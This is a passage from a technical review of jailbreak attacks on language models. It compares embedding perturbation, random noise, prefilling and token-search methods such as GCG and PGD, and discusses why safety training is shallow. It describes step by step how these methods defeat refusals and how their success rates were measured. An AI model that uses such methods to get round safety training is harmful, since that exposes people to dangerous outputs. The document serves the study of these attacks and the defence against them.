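The first term is the usual loss on the target y, and the second grows as the vectors move away from the originals. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

PEO attacks each prompt up to four times, with 100 steps per round. The first round uses the benchmark's own affirmative target. If keyword matching finds a refusal in the reply, the next round uses a longer target that adds the start of a numbered list. The last two rounds add a heading suited to a document or a procedure, and the final round combines it with a list number. The longer targets push the model into the body of an answer, because many replies had opened compliantly and then stalled. Each round starts from the original embeddings, since the previous round's vectors failed.

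Li and colleagues tested PEO on Vicuna, Llama 2 and two newer models, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They compared it with the appended-vector attack of Schwinn and colleagues, with a version of GCG that attacks one prompt at a time, and with BEAST, which builds a text suffix by beam search. A reply counted as harmful only if two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both said so. The first figure in each cell is for AdvBench and the second for 320 HarmBench requests:

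| Model | PEO | Appended vectors | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 78.7% / 49.7% | 46.2% / 33.4% | 29.0% / 21.9% | 24.6% / 43.8% |
| Llama 2 | 71.7% / 45.6% | 49.2% / 39.4% | 37.5% / 26.3% | 5.6% / 8.1% |
| Qwen3 | 72.7% / 37.5% | 18.3% / 24.1% | 8.5% / 6.9% | 4.6% / 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 75.6% / 50.0% | 18.1% / 16.9% | 23.5% / 19.4% | 15.2% / 16.9% |

PEO had the highest score in all eight comparisons, and still did when Li and colleagues used either judge alone or counted an attack as successful if either judge did. But its scores are well below the 100% that Schwinn and colleagues report for HarmBench, and it failed against all four models on 36.2% of the HarmBench requests.

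The appended-vector attack also did far worse in Li and colleagues' rerun than in its original tests. On Llama 2 and AdvBench it scored 49.2%, compared with the original 68.5% for a single reply and 100% when success in any of 20 replies counted. A likely cause is that Li and colleagues scored one randomly drawn reply per request and let the model write its own opening. Stricter judging does not explain the drop, because keyword matching gave the rerun an even lower score of 40.6%.

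It is unclear how much of PEO's lead comes from changing the prompt's own vectors, because the other attacks had only one round each. After its first round, PEO's keyword score on AdvBench was 21.7% for Llama 2 and 62.1% for Llama 3.2, while appended vectors scored 40.6% and 82.7%. Appended vectors also scored higher on Vicuna, and the two attacks were about even on Qwen3. The later rounds added between 19 and 38 percentage points to PEO's scores. Li and colleagues don't report the judges' verdicts after each round, which could show a different pattern, since the two scoring methods often disagree. On Llama 3.2, appended vectors scored 82.7% by keywords but 18.1% with the judges.

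Keyword matching also erred in the other direction, counting 21.8% of PEO's replies as refusals although both judges found them harmful. These replies often contained a word such as "illegal" in a warning or in the instructions themselves. The same flaw may explain why attacks on the Mistral base model in the 2024 preprint kept stopping at 97.7%, or 508 of 520 requests. Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that consistently failed, and 11 of them contain the word "illegal", so a compliant reply that repeated the request could have counted as a refusal.

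To test whether the altered prompts keep their meaning, Li and colleagues sorted PEO's 3,360 replies by the judges' verdicts. Both judges found 63.6% harmful, and they disagreed on another 13.9%. A further 3.4% were safe and contained a refusal phrase. Li and colleagues treat these three groups, about four fifths of the total, as responses to the original request. The remaining 19.0% neither refused nor gave harmful help. Some were off topic, including one that answered a request for dangerous instructions with a list of baking ingredients. This evidence is indirect, because the judges assessed whether a reply was harmful, not whether it answered the question. Still, such a high rate of harmful replies would be hard to explain if the perturbation had erased the request.

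Li and colleagues also replaced each altered vector with the token whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction, and recovered the original prompt exactly in every case. They therefore call the attack invisible. The result shows that a small change to the embeddings can overcome refusal, though invisibility is of little use to someone attacking a private copy of a model. Typing the recovered text into the model would not reproduce the attack, because the embedding table would supply the original vectors again.

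## Why changing vectors succeeds more often than changing words

Embedding attacks usually succeed on more requests than text attacks on the same model. One possible reason is that a vector can carry far more information than a token, which may give the attacker more control. Another is that gradient descent may find a good vector easily but a good sequence of tokens only with difficulty. Refusal may also be so fragile that almost any disturbance of the input prevents it.

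All three explanations can be true at once, but they have different consequences. If the gap comes from capacity, text attacks will stay weaker whatever algorithm researchers invent. If it comes from search, better algorithms should narrow it, and embedding attacks show what future text attacks might achieve. If it comes from fragile refusal, the fault is in safety training, and better training should help against both kinds of attack.

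### How much a vector can carry

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000). An embedding in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. By this count, one freely chosen vector gives an attacker as many options as a text of about 4,400 tokens.

The count is only an upper limit, because many tiny changes to a vector have no effect on the output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much control an attacker gets in practice. He gave small models a random string of tokens and added a perturbation to the vectors of the first *a* tokens. He then adjusted the perturbation with up to 300 steps of gradient descent, without limiting its size. The attack succeeded if the model's most likely continuation exactly matched a second random string of *t* tokens.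 Fort calls the perturbed vectors activations, but he changed them directly after the embedding layer, so they are what other papers call embeddings.

Longer targets are harder to force. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which half of the attacks succeed, and found that it grows in proportion to the number of vectors under attack:

t_max = κ · a

The constant κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one vector can dictate. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, it was about 128. A longer version of the law covers attackers with less freedom:

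t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here f is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different strings for which the same perturbation must work, each with its own target. A universal attack also has to work on many requests, but this probably weakens it much less than the formula suggests, because its targets all begin in nearly the same way, while Fort's targets were unrelated.

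To compare models, Fort calculated how many bits an attacker must control at the input to determine one bit of the output. He calls this ratio the attack resistance:

χ = d · p / (κ · log₂ V)

The numerator is a vector's size in bits (d numbers of p bits each), and the denominator is the number of output bits that the vector controls, for a vocabulary of V tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
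|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort stresses that χ varies little within the Pythia family, even though the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Across all eight models, however, χ varies more than threefold. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same length, but one vector controls three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1. Vector length clearly matters, but it does not alone determine how much control an attacker gets.

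Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised a single vector until a frozen model could reproduce a given text from it with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For texts made of random words, the limit was 72 tokens with Pythia-410M and 139 with Pythia-1.4B, close to the 70 and 128 that Fort found by a different method. Newer models allow more control. Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors are the same length as Pythia-1.4B's, reproduced 316 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 792 tokens of random words and 1,568 of ordinary prose.

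Prose takes up less of the vector's capacity because the model can predict much of it, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that the vector supplies about 4,900 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, or 7% of the theoretical maximum of 65,536.

Even 7% is far more than a jailbreak should need, because an affirmative opening is only a few tokens long and five tokens carry at most 75 bits. But 30 tokens of attack text carry about 450 bits, so by this measure words also have more than enough capacity.

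Fort compared the two kinds of attack on the smallest Pythia model. His text attack tried every token in the vocabulary in the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next position. It needed about eight attack tokens to force one output token, which makes a single token about 200 times weaker than a single vector. Based on bit counts, the difference should be about 520 times. The text attack was therefore more efficient per bit, needing 8.3 input bits for each output bit, compared with 21.7 for the vector attack. Fort considers these ratios close, given how different the attacks are, and takes them as support for the view that control depends on the number of bits an attacker can set. He attributes the text attack's advantage per bit to training, in which the model received only tokens. The two ratios would match if about six of the 16 bits in each number of the vector affected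 the output.

This comparison involves one very small model that wasn't trained to refuse anything. The text search never revised its earlier choices, and a better search would need fewer tokens, making words look even more efficient. Fort's results are good evidence that capacity limits how much exact text an attacker can dictate, but not that it limits text attacks on refusal, which need much less control.

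### Why words are harder to search

Gradient descent relies on the same straight-line approximation as the single-step method of Miyato and colleagues. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small change δ to a vector changes the loss by about g · δ. The error in this estimate shrinks roughly with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. An embedding attack can keep the estimate accurate by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each one.

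Replacing token i with token j moves the embedding all the way from Eᵢ to Eⱼ, and the attacker can't take a smaller step. The estimate g · (Eⱼ − Eᵢ) uses the gradient g at Eᵢ to predict the change in loss at Eⱼ, which may be far away. This estimate can help shortlist candidates, but the attacker has to run the model on them to find out which ones work. Optimising a vector and then replacing it with the nearest token doesn't avoid the problem, because the attack usually fails after the replacement.

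In Fort's experiment, a text attack that used no gradients needed about 12 attack tokens, and some 600,000 runs of the model, to force a single output token. An attack on one vector could dictate 24 tokens with at most 300 gradient steps. Schwinn and colleagues likewise described their 2023 embedding attack as several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time.

A failed text attack is hard to interpret because the model may resist every possible wording, or the algorithm may have missed one that works. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these cases.

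They first ran two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens in the user's message and had to make the model write a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA was the stronger attack. When its tokens came after the user's question, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a LLaMA model with chat training but no safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, which had both. When its tokens came before the question, its success rate on LLaMA fell to 2%. Fort's vectors, by contrast, were just as effective with up to 100 random tokens between them and the output, although he tested this only on the smallest Pythia model.

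To check whether the 8% on Vicuna meant that safety training worked, Carlini and colleagues built test problems that they knew had solutions. They put up to a million different short token sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it may close the bracket instead. They selected outputs that came up about once in a million tries and tested whether the attacks could find a sequence that produced them.

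ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems when it could change as many tokens as the known solution used, and 30.6% with ten times as many. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5% under the same two conditions. A solution of the right length always existed, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures. This is the clearest evidence that search limited text attacks. However, GPT-2 has no safety training, and getting a model to produce a rare next word is a different task from overcoming refusal.

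### Attacking the same model through images

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model receives alongside the text embeddings. The pixels can vary almost continuously, so gradients can guide the whole attack. The attack started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels for at most 500 steps to make the model more likely to open its reply with toxic text.

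The image attack succeeded in every case on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. LLaVA required a change to the image three to five times smaller than the others did, so design details affect how easy the attack is. MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its developers left the weights of the Vicuna model inside it unchanged, and text attacks had mostly failed on Vicuna.

An image attacker has less freedom than someone who can set the embeddings directly, because the image encoder must produce the vectors. But an image still has much more capacity than a prompt. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, contains 150,528 values. Either greater capacity or easier search could therefore explain why image attacks succeed, and only the tests with known solutions distinguish these explanations. The scoring was also lenient, because any reply containing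 the toxic phrase counted, including one in which Vicuna followed the phrase with a statement that it was joking.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also break safety-trained models. GCG appeared within months and largely confirmed the conjecture. Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that GCG succeeded against Llama 2 on 65.6% of AdvBench requests and 36.5% of those in HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. GCG had no more capacity than earlier text attacks, so something else must explain the improvement. An easier goal may be part of the reason, since GCG aims for an affirmative opening rather than a specific toxic phrase.

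### Random noise without any search

If refusal breaks under almost any disturbance, an attacker should be able to do without gradients. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, tested this with an attack they call Perturbed Embedding Vector (PEV). It adds random noise to every number in the prompt's embeddings:

E′ = E + Z, where each entry of Z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

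The model then writes its reply as usual. If the reply is safe, the attack draws new noise and tries again.

Dubey and colleagues tested PEV on six open-weight chat models with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of misuse. They chose σ for each model by trying several values on a small sample of requests. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or degenerate (off-topic or gibberish), and a person then read every reply labelled unsafe. Each chat model also answered each request 20 times without noise, to show how much repeated sampling achieves alone.

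| Model | σ | Length of noise relative to embeddings | Any of 20 replies unsafe, no noise | Any of 20 replies unsafe, with noise | Mean tries to first unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.016 | 2.06 | 8% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.99 | 13% | 93% | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.003 | 2.20 | 56% | 100% | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.008 | 0.06 | 97% | 100% | 1.7 |
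| Mistral-7B | 0.005 | 2.40 | 99% | 100% | 1.6 |

Dubey and colleagues report a 100% success rate on all six models. Repeated sampling explains almost all of this result for Mistral and SmolLM3, which nearly always gave at least one unsafe reply without noise. It explains little of the result for Llama, Qwen and Phi. Qwen's 100% also includes seven requests that needed more than 20 tries, one of which needed 160. The paper gives no results without noise for that many tries, so the fair comparison for Qwen is 93% with noise against 13% without it.

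The table gives bounds on the success rate of a single try. With noise, Llama took a mean of 1.8 tries, which implies that the average request produced an unsafe reply on at least about 55% of tries. Without noise, the average was at most 8%, because 92 of the 100 requests produced no unsafe reply in 20 tries. Noise therefore raised Llama's rate per try at least about sevenfold. For Qwen, the rate was at least 11% with noise and at most 13% without, so the table shows only that noise led many more requests to produce an unsafe reply.

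The results without noise may understate how well ordinary sampling works. Dubey and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 and sampled only from the likelier tokens, which suppresses unusual openings. An attacker with the weights can change these settings. Qi and colleagues broke Llama 2 on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests by varying them, without changing the prompt. Beyer and colleagues broke Llama 3.1 far more often than Dubey and colleagues did with repeated sampling alone, though they used other requests and more samples. A higher temperature might therefore achieve some of what noise does.

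The labelling was also lenient, because a reply counted as unsafe if it contained any part of the forbidden material, even if it repeated the same text in a loop. Nobody rated how useful the replies were. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which noise was the only one of six attacks to produce an unsafe reply. Seven of these are requests for personalised medical or financial advice, which many people would not consider dangerous.

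A prompt can keep its meaning even when the noise is twice as long as the embeddings, perhaps partly because random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction. In the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama embedding, noise of that length typically changes the embedding by only about 3% along its own direction. If the model recognises words mainly by a few directions, it can still read the prompt. Refusal would then have to depend on something the noise disrupts more easily, but Dubey and colleagues do not identify what that is.

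In the film-review experiments of Miyato and colleagues, random noise had much less effect than perturbations chosen by gradient. Their perturbations were about 2% as long as the embeddings, while PEV's noise, measured relative to Llama's embeddings, was about 100 times longer. Refusal is also an easier target than a fixed label, since the attacker accepts any harmful reply and can discard failures. Selecting one success from 20 random draws takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so such an attack uses very little of a vector's capacity.

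### How much a gradient adds to noise

In the same tests, optimised soft prompts broke only 58% of requests on Llama. Noise appears to do better than optimisation, but the comparison is uneven because PEV tried 20 different perturbations, while each soft prompt stayed fixed for 20 replies, most of which had the same outcome. On Mistral, the soft prompts scored 70%, compared with 99% without any attack, so they may have been poorly suited to that model.

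Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more even comparison in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, although with activations rather than embeddings. They perturbed one layer at a time, using either random noise or a direction computed from a gradient, and scaled both in the same way to match the activations, so only the direction differed. They used 100 AdvBench requests and an open-weight judge model.

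At the layer where each attack worked best, random noise succeeded on 41% of requests for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the gradient direction succeeded on 82%. For the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 45% and 74%. Both models almost never complied without an attack. Noise alone therefore accounts for roughly half of the attack's success, which supports the view that refusal is fragile. The rest depends on finding a good direction. When Gu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked at any layer, noise reached 96% on Llama and the gradient reached 99%. This measure hides most of the difference between the two attacks because each gets about 30 tries, one per layer.

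Refusal is also fragile when attackers change words. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, found that attackers can break safety training with little effort by randomly changing the text of a prompt. This fragility helps explain why attacks succeed at all, but it does less to explain why changing vectors succeeds more often than changing words.

### Safety training that stops after the opening

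Qi and colleagues offer an explanation for the fragility, which they call shallow safety alignment. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h = h₁ … hₘ to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂ … hₘ | x, h₁)

Safety training can bring the probability of a full answer close to zero by reducing only the probability that the model begins it. The probability that the model continues an answer once it has begun may then stay as high as it was before safety training.

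Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models to see whether real models have this weakness. They fed both versions the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Llama 2 also began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

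Much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from those openings. The base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made it begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In web text, a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused, so a model that learns to produce the opening needs little further training to complete the refusal.

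The training methods rarely teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for continuing.

The reverse experiment tested how easily such training can be undone by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's reply and letting it continue. Anyone who runs the model can do this. Llama 2 gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. These rates are a rough version of the baseline missing from the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*. They suggest that the opening alone could account for a good part of that attack's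 success on Llama 2, although the requests and the scoring were different.

Shallow refusal is also consistent with the noise results. If safety depends on the first few tokens, noise only has to change those to break it, and the model's other abilities can stay intact. Dubey and colleagues did not examine which tokens the noise changed, so this link is an inference.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method also concentrates the effect of safety training early in the reply, but has the model first write an assessment of the request and then a decision that determines how it answers. Someone with the weights could presumably prefill the decision too.

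Qi and colleagues tried to make refusal deeper. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness:

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
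| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Prefilling and sampling lost most of their effect, as expected if they rely on shallow refusal. GCG lost less and still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests, so an optimised prompt can do more than change the opening of the model's response.

Qi and colleagues did not test embedding attacks on the retrained model. Capacity may matter more there than against shallow refusal, because if a model can recover after 100 harmful tokens, an attacker may have to control a much longer stretch of the reply. Kuratov and colleagues' measurements suggest that a single vector can hold enough information to do that, while a short string of words may not.

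## Turning optimised vectors back into real text

An attacker can use optimised vectors only where they can set a model's embeddings directly, whereas they can send text to any language model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised text suffixes on small open-weight models and sent them to the commercial models of the time. At least one of several suffixes succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of 388 requests, against GPT-4 on 46.9% and against Claude 2 on 2.1%. An attacker would therefore gain a lot from discretisation, which turns optimised vectors into tokens. Researchers also need good text attacks to check whether a defence trained on vectors works against text.

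Embedding attacks are fast and usually succeed, but replacing each optimised vector with the closest token usually makes them fail.

### What goes wrong at the nearest token

The nearest token to a vector v is the token t that minimises ‖v − Eₜ‖, where Eₜ is the token's row in the embedding table. This choice does not depend on the attack's loss. If v has stayed close to the token it started from, replacing v with the nearest token undoes the attack, as Li and colleagues found when their altered prompts turned back into the original text. If v has moved far from every token, the loss at v is a poor predictor of the loss at even the nearest one.

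*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this failure with an attack that wastes computing power instead of seeking forbidden answers. The attack targets reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers placed one adversarial vector before each question and optimised it to make words such as "Wait" and "But" likely after each completed step. With this vector, a Llama-based reasoning model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 test questions, compared with 2% of them without it.

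When they replaced the vector with its nearest token, the loss typically went back to its level before training. They conclude that the projection error, which is the distance from the vector to the nearest token, is often larger than the perturbation the vector can tolerate. To test this, they trained two vectors, e₁ and e₂, from different random seeds and measured the loss along the line between them:

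e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂, with α from 0 to 1

The loss stayed low near both ends of the line, so small changes to either end vector do not raise it much. Replacing each point with its nearest token made the loss high along the whole line, including at the ends.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the vector more tolerant of changes by adding random noise to it at every training step. Training still converged with noise of 0.2, ten times the standard deviation of the values in the model's embedding table (about 0.02), but the loss stayed high after they replaced the vector with the nearest token. The size of the projection error therefore can't fully explain the high loss. Random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, whereas moving to the nearest token may cancel the displacement that made the attack work.

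They also tried replacing the vector with a token every 300 steps and resuming training from there. The loss jumped at each replacement and then fell, but the jumps did not shrink. Using other distance measures or ten vectors didn't help.

These tests don't rule out a text that has the same effect. One vector can carry far more information than one token, so perhaps no single token could have replaced it.

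In the end, Zhang and colleagues edited the model itself, replacing the embedding of a rare token, "!!!!!", with the adversarial vector so that typing the token triggers the endless reasoning. The altered versions of four models ran to the limit on every test question. But the attack works only if the victim runs the attacker's copy of the weights, so it doesn't work against a company that hosts its own model.

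### GCG, GBDA and PEZ

Other methods take real tokens into account throughout the optimisation. Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which keeps the suffix as real tokens at every step. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if another token replaced the current one. For each of 20 positions, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to find the true loss, and makes the best swap. A full attack repeats this 500 times and so tests 256,000 prompts. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works in much the same way but chooses one position before it compares tokens.

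Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimise a probability distribution over tokens. Their method, GBDA, gives each token j a score θⱼ at each position and turns the scores into random weights:

πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

In this formula, which is called Gumbel-softmax sampling, the gⱼ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and T is a temperature. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, Σⱼ πⱼEⱼ, which varies smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the result resembles an ordinary random choice of token. Because the average is still an approximation, GBDA draws several texts at the end and stops when one works. GBDA cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from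 93.0% to 3.0%.

PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps two copies of the prompt. P consists of free vectors, and P′ consists of the tokens nearest to them. PEZ computes the gradient at P′ but applies it to P, with step size γ:

P ← P − γ∇L(P′)

If PEZ kept only the tokens, a small step could snap back to the same token every time. Because it keeps two copies, small steps add up in P until a different token is nearest. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) notes that P can drift away from real tokens, and the gradient at P′ may then be a poor guide for updating P. PEZ worked well at finding prompts for image generators. On one set of pictures, its eight-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity to the original image, compared with 0.707 for prompts of about 77 tokens from a specialised tool.

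Zou and colleagues tested all four methods on 100 forbidden requests from AdvBench and 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly:

| Method | Requests, Vicuna | Requests, Llama 2 | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 99% | 56% | 88% | 57% |

PEZ and GBDA, the two methods that optimise continuous values, failed almost completely. They were also given much less computation than GCG. Every method ran for 500 steps, but each GCG step tried 512 prompts, while each PEZ or GBDA step updated only 16.

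### Projected gradient descent on relaxed tokens

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) showed that a relaxation could compete with GCG. The attack, PGD, gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position, where the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. The set of all such lists of weights is the probability simplex, which for three tokens is a triangle with a real token at each corner.

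Like GBDA, PGD gives the model a weighted average of token embeddings, but it draws no random samples and changes the weights directly by gradient descent. PGD allows less freedom than an embedding attack because an average of token embeddings can't lie outside the region they enclose.

A gradient step can make a weight negative or change the total. The simplex projection then finds the closest valid list, by subtracting a threshold ψ from every score sⱼ and replacing negative results with 0:

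pⱼ = max(sⱼ − ψ, 0)

The value of ψ is whatever makes the results add up to 1. This tends to leave many tokens with no weight at all.

Next, the entropy projection concentrates the remaining weight on fewer tokens. It uses the Gini index,

S(p) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

which is 0 when a single token has all the weight and approaches 1 when many tokens share it equally. Finally, PGD takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting prompt and records its loss. The optimisation normally continues from the weights, and the attack returns the best prompt it found along the way.

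### One step with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and one position has the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A gradient step adds 0.5 to A, adds 0.1 to B and subtracts 0.4 from C. The weights are now (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), which add up to 1.2.

To find the threshold ψ, the algorithm works out how many tokens can keep a positive weight. If all three did, ψ would be (0.9 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 1)/3, or about 0.07. C's score is below that, so its weight is 0. With A and B alone, ψ = (0.9 + 0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and both scores are above it. Subtracting 0.2 from the scores of A and B gives the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0).

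Their Gini index is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Suppose the target is 0.2. The entropy projection measures distance from the centre c, where the k tokens that still have weight share it equally. Here k is 2 and c is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The distance depends on the Gini index:

‖p − c‖² = Σⱼ pⱼ² − 1/k = 1 − S(p) − 1/k

A Gini index of 0.2 therefore gives a distance of R = √(1 − 0.2 − 0.5), or about 0.548. The current weights are 0.283 from the centre, so the projection moves them outwards along the same line until their distance is R. This gives about (0.887, 0.113, 0). A has the largest weight, so PGD selects A.

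The entropy projection makes this choice less disruptive. It moves the model's input from 30% to 11% of the way from A's embedding to B's, so replacing the input with A's embedding changes it by little more than a third as much.

The pseudocode that Geisler and colleagues print for this projection seems to have its test reversed. It leaves the current weights s unchanged if R ≥ ‖s − c‖, where c is the centre, and moves them otherwise. In the example, R is 0.548 and the distance is 0.283, so the printed rule would leave the weights at (0.7, 0.3, 0), with the Gini index still at 0.42. It would also pull weights that are already concentrated back towards the centre. A low Gini index means a large distance from the centre, so the rule should leave the weights unchanged only when that distance is at least R.

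*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same attack, repeats the reversed test but adds brackets that were missing from the formula for ψ. The reversed test is probably a printing error too. In the 2024 experiments, the weights did concentrate on a few tokens, although the simplex projection alone could have caused some of that.

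With more than two tokens, one pass of the entropy projection can miss its target. It would move weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.860, 0.228, −0.088), which is invalid because one weight is negative. Applying the simplex projection again gives (0.816, 0.184, 0), which has a Gini index of 0.30 instead of the target 0.2. Geisler and colleagues accept this error because the entropy projection runs again after every gradient step and eventually reaches the target.

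The attack also makes the length of the adversarial text continuous. Each position i has a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the attack adds log(mᵢmⱼ) to the attention score between positions i and j, which controls how much information passes between them. If both numbers are 1, the logarithm is 0 and the score doesn't change. If mᵢ is 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and position i has no effect. Gradient descent can therefore add or remove a token gradually.

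Even a list of real tokens may change when it is converted to text and tokenized again. If an attacker's tokens were "un" and "kind", for example, the tokenizer might read the typed word as the single token "unkind", which has a different embedding. According to the 2025 paper, PGD therefore converts its tokens to text and back before measuring the loss, and GCG normally discards any candidate that this conversion would change.

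### Sixty seconds on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 forbidden requests. For Vicuna, they report the success rate after 60 seconds per request:

| Attack | Success rate | Iterations per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, and its time per request is the total time divided by 25. In 60 seconds, PGD completed about 1,700 iterations and GCG completed about 18. GCG changes one token per iteration, so it reached 83% after at most about 18 swaps, which suggests that Vicuna was an easy target.

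PGD's lead is about four requests in 100, and Geisler and colleagues had tuned its settings on Vicuna with 50 of the requests. Its speed in making the affirmative target likely is better evidence for it. Across Vicuna and two Falcon models, PGD matched GCG with as little as a tenth of the computation.

The success rates rely on keyword matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the 29 phrases used, including "Sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". Gibberish can count as a success if it contains none of them, which may explain how GBDA scored 40% although it barely raised the probability of the target.

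Geisler and colleagues switched off parts of PGD to find out which ones mattered. The average loss on the target was 0.092 with neither variable length nor the entropy projection, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were between 0.009 and 0.014, so these differences could be due to chance. All three losses correspond to a probability of more than 90% for the exact target.

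Most of PGD's advantage over GBDA therefore seems to come from the choice of relaxation. At a low temperature, GBDA's samples resemble single tokens, but the distribution they are drawn from can remain spread over many tokens. A text drawn from that distribution at the end may differ from those that did well during the optimisation.

Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective text is much harder to find than effective relaxed prompts. In one attack on Falcon, PGD narrowed the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10, but ten options at each of 20 positions would still allow 10²⁰ different texts. PGD also sometimes ran for many iterations without finding better text.

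### Staying near the tokens by other means

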